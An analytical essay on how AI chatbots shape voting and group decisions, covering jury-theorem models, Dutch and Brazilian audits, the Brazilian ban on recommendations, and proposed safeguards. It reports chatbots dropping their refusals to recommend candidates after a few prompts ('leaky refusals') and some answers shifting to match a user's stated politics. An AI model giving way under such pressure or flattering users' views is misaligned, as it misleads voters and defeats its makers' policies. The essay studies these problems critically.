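*Condorcet's jury theorem* holds that if voters judge independently and each has a probability $p$ above one half of being right, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With $p$ = 0.55, the majority is right 57.5% of the time with three voters, about 84% with 101, and about 99.9% with 1,001. If $p$ is below one half, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

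The formula requires the voters to be *independent*, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Their errors then mostly cancel out. Real voters have never been fully independent, because neighbours read the same newspaper and talk to each other, so we can't expect 99.9% from an actual county.

### Two hundred copies of one mistake

Now suppose 200 of the 1,001 voters copy a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. Each of them improves from 55% to 80%, and the average across all voters rises to 60%. But the majority's chance of being right falls from 99.9% to about 80%.

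When the chatbot is wrong, the 200 voters who follow it all vote wrong. The other 801 voters cast about 441 correct votes on average, but a majority needs 501, so the county is almost always wrong too.

The number of copiers needed for this is surprisingly small. If a share $c$ of voters copies the adviser and the adviser errs, only the others can vote correctly, and a share $p$ of them does. The majority can be expected to err when

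$$(1-c)\,p < \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad c > 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

For $p$ = 0.55 the threshold is about 9%, or 91 of the 1,001 voters.

| Voters who copy | Majority right when the adviser is wrong | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 93% | 98.6% |
| 91 | 50% | 90% |
| 150 | 1% | 80.3% |
| 200 | Almost never | 80.0% |

The change is more abrupt in a larger electorate. With 100,000 voters, the majority would almost certainly still choose correctly if 8,000 people copied the adviser's mistake, but would almost certainly choose wrongly if 10,000 did.

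The threshold depends heavily on how often the other voters are right. It is under 4% if they are right 52% of the time, and almost 29% if they are right 70% of the time. In the British surveys, about one person in twenty had asked AI for help with a vote, and presumably only some of them copied the answer. So most electorates are probably still below 9%, but nobody knows $p$ for a real ballot measure, and on a technical one $p$ could easily be close to a half.

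A voter who is right 55% of the time and only wants to vote correctly should follow an adviser that is right 80% of the time. But when many voters do this, the adviser gets too much weight in total. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that a group of independent judges does best when each judge's vote counts in proportion to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the judge is right. This weight is 1.39 for the chatbot and 0.20 for an ordinary voter, so the chatbot should count for about as much as seven voters, but in the example it gets 200 votes.

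This weakens the defenders' argument that a chatbot only has to beat a coin toss, because a chatbot that does so improves the average vote but may not improve the group's decision.

### Opinion leaders, better advisers and second opinions

The philosopher David Estlund objected to this kind of pessimism in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (1994). He argued that people can be influenced by the same leader and still be independent in the sense the theorem needs. Under certain conditions, deferring to a leader can even make individual voters, and therefore the group, more likely to be right.

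Suppose a local engineer explains how to read passenger forecasts, and afterwards each voter is right 60% of the time, whether or not the engineer's own conclusion is right. He has influenced all the voters without passing his mistakes on to them.

Estlund's point is correct, but the condition would be hard for chatbot users to meet, because they would have to reject the chatbot's wrong answers as often as they accept its right ones. The fairly discerning voter in the earlier example accepted 95% of the right answers but rejected only 40% of the wrong ones. If all 1,001 voters were like her, the majority would be right only when the chatbot was, which is 90% of the time. She is right 89.5% of the time on her own, so the county would gain almost nothing by adding the other thousand voters.

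Another reply is that the adviser may be better than the unaided group, which is plausible for small groups. An 11-member transport committee whose members are each right 55% of the time gets only 63% of its decisions right, so it would do better by copying the chatbot. With these figures, the same is true of any group of fewer than about 70 people.

It can hold for large groups too, if most people share a misconception. When 1,001 independent voters are each right only 45% of the time, the majority is right less than once in a thousand votes. If 200 of them copy the chatbot, which is right 80% of the time, the majority is also right about 80% of the time. The same number of copiers would make the majority less accurate if voters were slightly well-informed instead, and before the vote it is hard to tell which kind of electorate a county has.

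Voters could also consult different advisers. If the 200 copiers split evenly among four chatbots, each right 80% of the time and independent of the others, the majority is right about 98% of the time. This works only if the chatbots make different mistakes, and four chatbots trained on much the same web pages may be little more reliable together than one alone.

People also tend to miss this kind of overlap. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, list *correlation neglect* among the obstacles to good public discussion. It means treating sources that share an origin as if they were independent, which makes people overconfident. If three neighbours all asked ChatGPT and then tell a voter that the passenger forecast is too optimistic, the voter may count this as three independent opinions.

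Most people give advice some weight rather than copying it outright, and if that weight is small, the group may still be protected from the adviser's mistakes. Suppose right advice raises each voter's accuracy from 55% to 58% and wrong advice lowers it to 52%. When the chatbot is wrong, the majority of 1,001 voters will still be right about 90% of the time, and the majority of a larger electorate will be right nearly every time. But if wrong advice lowers everyone's accuracy to 49%, a large electorate will almost always repeat the chatbot's mistake. A small influence on every voter can therefore do as much damage as a tenth of voters copying the chatbot outright.

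### Votes without a correct answer

All of this assumes that the vote has a correct answer. Many votes don't, or have one for only part of the question, as with the bus loan.

The theorem can still apply if we define a correct vote as the one the voter would cast, by her own standards, after studying the question. Even then, the majority decision can be wrong although most individual votes are right, because supporters and opponents of the loan may be misled at different rates, as in the AI proxy example. And if a chatbot changes the voter's standards, there is no fixed standard for judging whether her vote is correct.

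For most elections, the more useful question is which way a shared adviser pushes people. Researchers can test part of this by giving a chatbot descriptions of voters whose views clearly fit one party and checking which party it names.

### Two parties in the Netherlands

Shortly before the parliamentary election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat the profiles of fictitious voters, asked which parties suited them, and compared the chatbots with the voting aids Kieskompas and StemWijzer. Accounts of the test's size differ. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) gives 200 typical profiles for each party in parliament, while Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives 1,500 in total.

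The authority's announcement, *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), reports that the chatbots put either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases. For one chatbot the figure was over 80%. If the profiles were spread evenly over 15 parties, an accurate adviser would put one of these two first about 13% of the time. The chatbots almost never named some parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA) and the farmers' party BBB, even for voters whose views matched theirs exactly.

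Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Euronews that one party on each side had "sucked up all the votes in that corner". He suggested that when a model places a voter on the right, it picks the party that seems a safe choice there, and may not distinguish between parties that agree on most issues. Fame probably explains part of this, since these two parties were expected to win the most seats, but not all of it, because the chatbots also recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with less media coverage, surprisingly often.

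Voters on both the left and the right would move away from smaller parties and the centre, toward two large rivals that disagree about almost everything. A test that compared only the left's total with the right's might therefore show no bias.

Which parties chatbots favor also depends on the question. IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for* describes a test in which ChatGPT recommended the centrist party D66 about three-quarters of the time, without being told what the voter meant by "good for the Netherlands". Grok usually recommended the right-leaning VVD, Gemini's recommendation changed, and Microsoft's Copilot declined to give one. The chatbots disagreed when they had little information about the voter, but tended to recommend the same two parties when they had a full profile. Someone who asks several chatbots may therefore get less varied advice the more she tells them.

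University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports a similar pattern with other parties. Danish researchers built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a questionnaire, then asked several models to recommend a party. The models recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance far too often, and some never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first.

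The models' own answers to political questions were centrist or left of centre. Yet one of the parties they recommended most, Liberal Alliance, is well to the right on the economy. A model's own answers are therefore a poor guide to what it will recommend. The researchers gave the models no background material, so a chatbot that searches the web might give better recommendations.

### Parties the chatbots hardly knew

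The Dutch authority repeated its test on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral before the March 2026 municipal elections. When a chatbot named a first choice, it was a local party 1% of the time, according to ANP's *Chatbots die stemadvies geven, negeren lokale partijen, klaagt AP*. Local parties had won 36% of the vote at the previous municipal elections. Security.NL's *AP adviseert opnieuw om AI-chatbots niet te gebruiken voor stemadvies* adds that the chatbots withheld advice in response to only 7% of requests and could hardly name any local parties.

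The 36% is a rough benchmark, because the test profiles may not have resembled the voters in each town, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. If 5% of voters followed a chatbot's first choice and would otherwise have voted like everyone else, local parties would lose about 1.75 percentage points.

The authority says the models' training data contain little about local parties, so the chatbots disadvantage them without anybody intending it. Competition between companies doesn't correct this kind of mistake, so a voter in a small town could ask all five chatbots and never hear of the party that runs her council.

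A shared adviser's mistakes can at least be easier to catch when everybody sees the same ones. Before the same elections, people consulted an AI-generated voting aid called Keus.nl 70,000 times. Joop's *Volgens AI vormen D66 en GL een partij* reports that Keus.nl asked residents of Gouda, which is inland, about managing dunes, and could match them with a party that didn't exist. Newspapers noticed, parties said they were considering legal action, and the maker took it offline. Mistakes in private chatbot conversations are harder to find, and if the chatbot leaves out a party, nothing in the answer shows the user that it's missing.

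### From individual votes to a margin

None of these tests measured how many voters followed the advice. To get from individual effects to an outcome, we need the share of voters who consult the adviser ($s$), the share of those whose vote it changes ($m$), and the net direction of the changes ($d$), which is the share moving toward yes minus the share moving toward no. In a yes-or-no vote, everyone who switches takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other, so

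$$\text{change in margin} = 2\,s\,m\,d$$

The following figures are an illustration, not a forecast. The 7% comes from undecided voters in the British questionnaire experiment, and the figure for a chatbot might be quite different.

| Share consulting | Share of them moved | Net direction | Change in margin | Votes out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 20% | 0.04 points | 40 |
| 10% | 7% | 20% | 0.28 points | 280 |
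| 10% | 7% | 100% | 1.4 points | 1,400 |
| 50% | 7% | 20% | 1.4 points | 1,400 |
| 50% | 7% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, 10,000 people consult the chatbot and 700 change their vote, 420 to yes and 280 to no. In the last row, 3,500 votes change but the result stays the same. So the direction of the changes matters as much as the number of people who consult the chatbot, and surveys of chatbot use don't measure direction.

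A net direction above zero doesn't prove that the chatbot is biased. If many voters had overestimated what the loan would cost them, an accurate adviser would also move more people to yes than to no. That would still be steering, but few people would object to it. To distinguish bias from accurate advice, researchers have to compare the advice with each voter's own priorities, as the Dutch authority tried to do.

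The same calculation works for the Dutch election, except that a voter who leaves a third party for one of the two leading parties changes the gap between the leaders by one vote instead of two. International IDEA's *Parliamentary Elections, 29 October 2025* gives 13,589,128 registered voters and a turnout of 78.3%, so about 10.6 million people voted. Suppose 10% of them asked a chatbot, and it changed the votes of 7% of those who asked. Suppose also that all of these voters left third parties, and that for every hundred of them, PVV gained 25 more votes than D66. PVV would then gain about 18,600 votes on D66, or 0.18 percentage points.

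That could matter when the race for first place is this close (D66 got 16.9% and PVV 16.8%), but it is worth only about a quarter of a seat in the 150-seat parliament. The 10% is also a high estimate, because it comes from the Dutch survey of intentions, not from actual use. D66 won even though the chatbots seldom put it first in the authority's test, so whatever influence they had didn't decide the result.

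Small shifts matter more if the same chatbot causes them in many places. Suppose 1,000 local referendums would have ended with margins spread evenly between 10 points for yes and 10 points for no. A shift of 0.28 points would reverse only about 14 of them, but all in the same direction. A thousand local newspapers with different owners would be unlikely to all shift results the same way.

Timing may make such shifts harder to correct. de León, Votta and colleagues point out that many Dutch voters turn to voting aids only days before an election, and expect chatbot users to do the same. If a chatbot leaves out a party that week, the party has little time to find out and complain.

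### When AI drafts the compromise

Members of an assembly or committee, unlike voters in a booth, usually have to agree on a text, and an AI can influence them by writing the proposal that everybody discusses.

The best-known system of this kind is the "Habermas Machine", named after Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule combined these predicted rankings to select a statement. The members then wrote criticisms of it, and the system revised it.

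The research involved 5,734 people. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The human mediators were participants, not professionals, so this is a fairly low standard of comparison. More importantly, members' views often moved closer together. The successful statements reflected the majority's position but also included the dissenters' objections. Tessler and colleagues got similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

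Convergence is a good sign if people changed their views because they learned something from one another. But they may also have changed their views because they all read the same well-written draft. The members didn't talk to each other directly, so everything they learned about the group's position came through the machine.

Critics of such systems argue that whoever drafts the compromise sets its terms. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed a similar power in 1978, in a model where officials choose the budget that voters may accept or reject. Suppose five committee members want to borrow 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 million dollars for buses, and each prefers the sum closest to her own. If they reject the draft, they borrow nothing. A draft of 12 million passes, because four members prefer it to nothing. A draft of 38 million also passes, with three votes, because the member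 who wants 20 million is slightly closer to 38 million than to zero. Any sum between zero and 40 million can win a majority, so the drafter can raise the loan from 12 million to 38 million even though every member can still vote no.

The Habermas Machine has some protection against this, because it writes several drafts and chooses among them by predicting members' preferences. If one of the drafts is for 20 million, it should win, because that sum beats any other in a head-to-head vote. But if the drafts are for 30, 34 and 38 million, the committee will end up with 30 million unless a member's criticism brings back 20 million. So the round of criticism is probably the most valuable part of the design, provided that members know what they want before they read the first draft.

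Enríquez and colleagues defend this kind of help, arguing that AI should summarise, translate and moderate large public discussions but shouldn't reach conclusions for people. They prefer this to delegating votes because it keeps the exchange of reasons that changes minds. But summarising is harder to separate from reaching conclusions than they suggest. When a model condenses 10,000 comments on the bus loan into one page, what it includes determines which objections most people will read. They acknowledge part of this problem when they note that AI summaries often underrepresent minority views.

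A fairly simple experiment could show how much the drafter matters. Researchers would collect private opinions from many similar groups, then randomly assign each group one of several drafters, including a human. If groups that started with the same range of views reached the same final positions with every drafter, the drafts probably reflected the members' views, but if the positions differed by drafter, the drafter influenced the outcome.

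### Accepting a decision one voted against

A group also needs its losing side to accept the result. Political scientists call this *losers' consent*, and it depends less on the outcome than on whether people think the procedure was fair.

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether AI can help with this. They randomly assigned 181 online workers to have an AI interview or not, and to use a visual display or not. In the 45-minute interview, an AI asked about the person's life and their views on the minimum wage, race and gender in hiring, and whether companies should favour domestic workers. The display showed interviewees as small figures, arranged by how strongly a model predicted they would support a proposal, such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour. Users could correct their own position. Before seeing the decision, they had to open three profiles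 from across the range, where they heard people describe their experiences in their own voices.

All participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had used the display rated the decisions as more legitimate, reported more trust, and saw the others as more rational and worthy of respect. They didn't consistently become more curious about the other side or more willing to engage with it, partly because hearing opposing views sometimes made the divisions more obvious.

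Encouragingly, people accept a loss more readily after hearing from those who disagree. But this was a small study, and the participants had little at stake, since nobody's wages depended on the decision. They also rated how legitimate the process seemed, which isn't the same as how legitimate it was. A display that helps people accept a fair decision might work just as well for a steered one, for example if the system picked unusually likeable supporters of the winning side. Researchers could check this by slanting the selection for some participants. If those people accepted the result just as readily, their acceptance would be poor evidence that the process had been fair.

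The researchers Revel and Pénigaud think AI tools that look for common ground may help a group discover what its members want and where they might agree, but warn against using them to make binding decisions or to justify political outcomes after the fact. They also warn of gradual disempowerment. In their view, preferences depend on the setting in which people express them, so a model that summarises preferences seldom captures something that existed independently of that setting.

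For the bus loan, this would let a county use an AI draft to start a public meeting but not to replace the vote. Even that limit could weaken if the council adopted the AI's draft unchanged year after year. As with the transport committee and its adviser, a record of members' earlier positions would help show whether the draft was determining their decisions. The council could also sometimes ask a second drafter, human or AI, to write a draft from the same opinions.

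## Can rules separate informing voters from telling them how to vote?

Brazil tried to draw this line seven months before its October 2026 general election. On March 2, the judges of the Superior Electoral Tribunal (TSE) unanimously passed *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026). One clause forbids AI providers to "rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise" candidates, campaigns or parties, even if the user asks. A second clause forbids them to give opinions, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone politically, "directly or indirectly". Together the two clauses form a broad *recommendation ban*.

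Kassio Nunes Marques, the judge who drafted the resolution, told the court that the ban should prevent "algorithmic interference" in how people decide their vote. So the court treats advice as interference even when a voter has asked for it and can ignore it, a view close to that of critics who worry about preference shaping. Nunes Marques didn't explain how the interference works. He praised campaigning in the "real world" as immune to algorithms, and the same resolution expressly allows campaigners to hand out leaflets in squares and street markets.

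Brazilians may therefore take voting advice from a stranger with a leaflet but not from ChatGPT. Everybody can see which side the leaflet supports, whereas *IA e eleições* (Fernandes, 2026) defends the ban by arguing that a chatbot's analytical answer looks like an impartial verdict. The ban can still be called paternalistic because it applies "even if the user asks", though the court can reply that it is protecting the election as well as the person asking.

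The ban also covers "equivalent technology", which the resolution doesn't define, so Dutch-style voting advice applications might be illegal in Brazil too.

### What Brazilian critics objected to

Some of the groups one might expect to oppose the ban had asked for it. Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026), writing for three organisations that work on free expression and the internet, call the ban very welcome in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*. They cite a survey in which 9.7% of Brazilians used chatbots as a source of information, and worry that because the answers are private and personalised, nobody else can see them and catch the mistakes. They object to other parts of the resolution, such as a rule that lets judges make the accused prove that AI-generated content is lawful.

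However, their summary of the ban shows how easily it can be broadened. They write that it forbids prioritising *information about* candidates, while the resolution refers only to prioritising candidates. Any answer has to put some information first, so under their wording a chatbot could say almost nothing about an election.

Erikson, by contrast, objects to the ban itself, because it gives up the help that chatbots could offer people who know little about politics. In *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026*, Nascimento (2026) complained in August that Brazil had a rule but no public tests of whether chatbots obeyed it. Journalists had already found that some didn't. In April, after the court had published the rules, AFP reporters asked chatbots for the best candidates and got rankings from ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini (*¿Votar según el chatbot?*, 2026). One of ChatGPT's top picks was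 the governor of São Paulo, who had already said he wouldn't run for president.

### Ranking in 66%, 78% and 90% of answers

The most detailed record of compliance comes from *Boca de IA* (2026), by the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio). Researchers opened new free accounts with seven chatbots and started a new conversation for each question. They asked who was running for president, whom to vote for, and who would be the best president, both overall and for crime, health and the economy. They also asked who would be the best governor in each of five states. They repeated the exercise in May. The table shows the share of answers that ranked candidates, with July figures from Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026).

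| Chatbot | March | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% | 85% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% | 94% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% | 82% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% | 76% |
| Average | 66% | 78% | 90% |

ITS Rio says it ran the first round before the court published the resolution, although Exame's *Eleições* (2026) dates the work to March and April. Either way, ranking became more common after the ban.

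But the rise between March and May comes entirely from Meta AI, which refused election questions in March and got a new model in April. Without Meta AI, the average fell from 77% to 74%. The samples were also tiny. The May percentages are all multiples of one eleventh, so ChatGPT's rise from 82% to 91% probably reflects a single answer.

The increase in July was broader, but the July questions covered governors in all 27 states. Chatbots ranked candidates for governor in 93% of answers and candidates for president in 81%, so adding states would have raised the average even if no chatbot had changed its behavior.

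ITS Rio's results depend most on how it defined a breach. It admits that the resolution's four verbs are unclear and that no court had interpreted them, so it chose its own reading and counted any ranking as a breach, even a list ordered by opinion polls. By July, it also counted answers that mentioned only a few candidates without giving a reason for the selection. Every time someone asked Claude for the best candidate that month, it declined to give an opinion, then gave an overview that put the candidates in order. ITS Rio counted each of these answers as a breach.

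ITS Rio has a good argument for being strict. Karina Santos, who helps run the study, says in Folhapress' *Estudo mostra que 85% dos chatbots de IA ranqueiam ou priorizam pré-candidatos* (2026) that a chatbot can subtly favour a candidate through the order of the names or the qualities it mentions. Listing candidates in poll order is also a problem, because a voter who asks who is best is told who is ahead, and candidates with little support rarely appear. In May, Perplexity cited odds from Polymarket, a foreign betting site whose election contracts Brazil had just prohibited.

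Still, a strict reading of the ban treats very different answers alike. When asked about crime in May, Grok suggested one candidate for his record of reducing violence in his state and another for voters who wanted tougher national policies. That answer leaves the choice of goal to the voter, but the ban forbids it just as it forbids telling everyone to vote for the same candidate.

### One set of answers, three verdicts

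Two months after ITS Rio found rankings in 94% of ChatGPT's answers, a study led by Diogo Rais found none in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had hired Rais, a professor of election law and former substitute electoral judge, to lead the study, which covered four chatbots. According to Correio Braziliense's *Apesar de problemas, plataformas de IA tem cumprido normas do TSE* (2026), his team asked 22 questions on September 9. ChatGPT and Grok never ranked candidates, while Gemini did so in 13.6% of answers and Claude in 22.7%. Overall, the four chatbots complied with the rules about two-thirds of the time, and their most common failure was passing judgment on a candidate.

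Rais didn't count citations of officially registered polls as rankings. He thought they helped people choose and were good for democracy. ITS Rio, however, would have counted a list in poll order as a breach.

Suppose 100 Brazilians ask a chatbot which candidate is best. The table applies three readings of the ban to the same hypothetical answers.

| What the chatbot does | Answers | No ranking of any kind | Cited polls allowed | Only naming a favourite forbidden |
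|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines and lists nobody | 10 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Lists candidates in the order of a cited poll | 60 | Breach | Allowed | Allowed |
| Lists a few candidates without giving a reason | 20 | Breach | Breach | Allowed |
| Names one candidate as the best | 10 | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Total breaches | 100 | 90 | 30 | 10 |

So the definition alone could account for much of the gap between the two studies, though perhaps not all of it. The studies used different questions, and OpenAI paid for the one in which its chatbot came first. The chatbots may also have changed. The resolution took effect on publication, but Correio Braziliense dates the AI rules from August 16, when official campaigning began. Companies may have waited until then to adjust their products.

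Two days before the October 4 vote, another Brazilian research institution, FGV, published findings that gave some support to both sides. *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* (Caparroz, 2026) reports that the chatbots it surveyed avoided recommending a candidate. But when they mentioned both President Lula and his main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, they named Lula first in 98.7% of answers. Caparroz doesn't take this as a sign of political preference. Lula was the incumbent and led many polls, which could explain the order.

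Whether the order breaches the ban depends on what "prioritise" means. If it covers the order of names, no fixed order complies, since even an alphabetical list always favours the same people. A chatbot could shuffle the names for each user, which would remove the average advantage without withholding anything.

### Did the ban change anything?

By the autumn, chatbots in Brazil rarely told people outright whom to vote for, but this may have little to do with the ban. Such recommendations were also very rare in the Princeton test before the US midterms, where no ban applied. Researchers could isolate the ban's effect by asking the same chatbots the same questions, in the same language, about Brazil and about a country without a ban. If the chatbots ranked candidates less often when asked about Brazil, the ban probably made a difference.

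Enforcement has been slow. The paragraph containing the ban specifies no penalty, and AFP reported doubts about sanctions in April. But the resolution requires companies to file compliance plans with deadlines and measurable indicators. According to JC's *Empresa criadora do ChatGPT apresenta plano de conformidade para as Eleições 2026* (2026), the court was still reviewing these plans on September 9, less than a month before the vote. JC's list of companies that had filed plans doesn't include Anthropic, DeepSeek or Perplexity.

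In its plan, OpenAI describes safeguards against vote recommendations but warns that they can't guarantee error-free results because of how AI models currently work. This description of the technology is reasonable, and also convenient for OpenAI. A court that accepted it could set a maximum rate of breaches in a standard test, much as food regulators do for contaminants, instead of imposing a ban that every chatbot will sometimes violate.

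Archegas (2026), in *Como a Justiça Eleitoral está aplicando as novas regras de IA?*, reports novel interpretations and difficulties in how courts applied the AI rules during the campaign. So far, no court appears to have issued a ruling that applies the recommendation ban to a chatbot, and ITS Rio doesn't appear to have published a round from the election itself. The meaning of the four verbs therefore remains open.

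### Refusals that don't hold

Other countries have mostly left the question to companies. NPR reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published election policies before the US midterms. Microsoft and SpaceX, which makes Grok, did not, and Meta's policy doesn't mention its chatbot. Anthropic promises accurate and balanced answers. Google focuses on reliable voting information and preventing abuse. OpenAI's policy comes closest to addressing the dispute over influence, since it says ChatGPT shouldn't manipulate users or hide relevant facts or views "to nudge them in a particular direction".

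That promise rules out deliberate, hidden slants but not unintended ones, such as the neglect of local parties in the Dutch tests.

Policies against recommending a candidate have also been easy to get around. In NPR's test with invented New York voters, every chatbot except Gemini dropped its refusal within two or three prompts and listed candidates who matched the voter's stated politics. Tim Chambers, who led the tests for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, calls these "leaky refusals". Anthropic objected that part of his team's testing may have bypassed Claude's safeguards, but this objection concerns the accuracy figures, not NPR's test.

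A refusal that still lets a recommendation through may be worse than an open recommendation, because a voter who has just read that the chatbot won't tell her how to vote may take the list that follows for neutral information. But Gemini's result suggests that a company can make its chatbot refuse consistently if it wants to, at least against a few simple attempts to get around the refusal.

### Disclosure and intent

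The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a different kind of rule on July 1. Under its draft policy statement, a company that steers its chatbot toward "undisclosed ideological objectives" may be deceiving consumers. According to The New Republic (2026), the legal theory is that companies advertise their chatbots as accurate, so users don't expect a hidden agenda. The public could comment until July 31, and the statement was still a proposal when the magazine wrote about it that month.

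Brazil forbids a recommendation even if it is honest and the voter wants it, while the FTC would object only to a hidden aim. Under the FTC's proposal, a chatbot that openly called itself conservative could presumably recommend Republicans. The proposal also shares the weakness of defining manipulation as intentional hiding. If a chatbot leans left because of the text it learned from, its maker may have no objective to disclose.

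The New Republic mainly objects that the government would decide what counts as ideological. Its article is an opinion piece, but it points to a real problem in the draft. The FTC's only example of a company that might be tempted to slant its chatbot is Anthropic. Grok's maker had changed Grok's instructions several times to suit Elon Musk's views, but it appears only in a footnote on how companies advertise accuracy. Neutrality is also hard to measure. In a 2025 study by Stanford and Dartmouth researchers, more than 10,000 Americans rated chatbots' political answers and saw nearly every major model as leaning left. Of the eight companies whose models they rated, they saw Grok's maker as the second most left-leaning.

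The European Union's AI Act lists systems intended to influence elections or people's voting behaviour among its high-risk uses. The EU has postponed the duties for such systems, which include risk management and human oversight, until December 2027. General chatbots probably fall outside the category, because it depends on the purpose the provider gives a system, and no provider presents its general chatbot as a tool for influencing votes. The duties would therefore cover a campaign's persuasion bot but probably not ChatGPT, even if ChatGPT unintentionally changed more votes.

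The EU's political advertising rules, which already apply, require platforms to disclose who paid for an advertisement and how it was targeted. Erikson reports that the major platforms responded by no longer accepting political advertisements in the EU, so a transparency requirement can work like a ban if complying is too much trouble. She wants similar disclosures to cover chatbots, since OpenAI is testing advertisements in ChatGPT. This would address paid influence, the form of influence that voters would most clearly reject if they knew about it. OpenAI told the Brazilian court that it carries no political advertising, so for now the rule would mostly guard against a future problem.

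### Asking the voter for her criteria first

Some safeguards would still let voters ask for a recommendation. For example, a chatbot could ask a voter what matters to her before it says anything about the ballot. In the bus loan case, she would write down that she cares about rents and her daughter's trip to work before the chatbot could bring up public debt. This addresses preference shaping directly, because the chatbot has less opportunity to give her the standard she uses to judge its advice.

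Telling a chatbot more about a voter doesn't correct bad matching, since the Dutch authority found bad matches even when chatbots had complete voter profiles. It may also encourage chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026) describes a test in which the campaign group Eko asked four chatbots the same 25 questions while posing as a right-wing, a progressive and a neutral Brazilian. Some answers changed with the user's politics, so a voter should probably state her priorities but not her party.

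Nobody appears to have tested this safeguard by randomly assigning voters to it. Enríquez and colleagues propose something similar, a short round of reflection when people first meet a contentious topic, and compare it to the prompts that social media sites have used to discourage abusive posts. They also warn that users may prefer being validated to being challenged. A company that judges its chatbot by user satisfaction would then have a reason to drop the extra step.

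### Several options and visible sources

A chatbot could also present several candidates and the case for each. This mainly addresses deference, because the voter has to make at least one comparison herself. It might also keep a chatbot that many people use from sending thousands of them to the same candidate.

Evidence from older tools is only moderately encouraging. The British voting advice application showed users how well every party matched their views, and the top-ranked party still gained support among undecided voters. Nobody seems to have tested how votes change when a chatbot offers several options. A shortlist of three also doesn't help the fourth candidate, and under ITS Rio's reading of Brazil's ban, a shortlist without a stated reason would be a breach.

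Visible sources help with factual errors and, to some extent, with hidden influence. A voter who sees that a claim about the loan comes from a toll-road company can discount it. But chatbots don't always show which sources they used. Rondônia Digital's *Estudo inédito* (2026) reports on 1,269 answers that a Brazilian company collected in September. In those answers, ChatGPT credited 14 of every 100 sources it consulted, while Gemini credited all of them. The company sells a service that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, so an independent team should check these figures.

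Links protect only people who open them. The FTC's draft claims that more than 90% of the time, consumers accept AI answers without checking them, a figure The New Republic traces to Anthropic's research on its own users. Some people may check where Anthropic can't see it, but the share who check is probably low.

A visible source can also mislead. NPR reports that campaigns now write material for chatbots to pick up and repeat, and that chatbots relied on less trustworthy websites when someone asked about attacks on a candidate. Enríquez and colleagues write that a manipulative system could be completely transparent about how it works and still undermine people's deliberation.

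### Audits that others can repeat

Independent audits address steering because they can reveal slants that no single user would notice. The Dutch authority and ITS Rio have in effect already done such audits, and both found problems. But audits may not lead companies to fix the problems. Erikson expects press coverage to pressure them, but the Dutch authority found serious failures again five months after its first warning.

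Chatbots are difficult to audit. Santos points out that their answers change with the context, the day, the user and each update, so a single test soon goes out of date. In response, ITS Rio collects answers every day and offers the archive to outside researchers, according to the project's website. Audits should also compare individual products, because in tests by Innovating for the Public Good, accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors.

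Erikson suggests that a politically independent agency could oversee the audits, or that governments could require companies to hire outside auditors, as the EU does under its Digital Services Act. The second option is easier to set up, but the Brazilian dispute shows its risk. Readers can't tell how much Rais's milder verdict reflects OpenAI's money, his more lenient definition or better behaviour by the chatbots. Publishing all the questions and answers would largely solve this, because anyone could then score the answers under a different reading of the rule.

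### Voting aids run by the public

The Brazilian court has also built its own chatbot, ChatVote. It answers questions about the election rules, when and where to vote, and how to justify not voting, according to Último Segundo's *TSE cria ferramenta de IA para acesso a informações das eleições* (2026). Senado Notícias' *TSE oferece assistente virtual aos tribunais regionais para orientar eleitores* (2026) reports that by October 23, two days before the date set for a runoff, the court had offered the chatbot to regional courts for their own websites.

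ChatVote keeps to information more strictly than any commercial chatbot, and it addresses errors that can make someone lose her vote. The court says it monitors the quality of the answers, but there seems to be no independent test of them. Because ChatVote is a guide to voting procedures, a Brazilian who wants help choosing a governor still has a reason to use ChatGPT.

The evidence is better for an aid that explains the choices themselves. In the California experiment, the chatbot that answered from the state's official voter guide informed people better than the guide itself, at least while they could use the chatbot. The guide was also public, so opponents of a measure could read it and object to it.

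A public aid could go further and match voters with parties, but somebody would have to choose the questions. Dutch editors choose them openly, and parties can complain about the list of questions before the election. A government that banned commercial advice and ran the only matching tool would have more power over voters' attention than any chatbot company has now.
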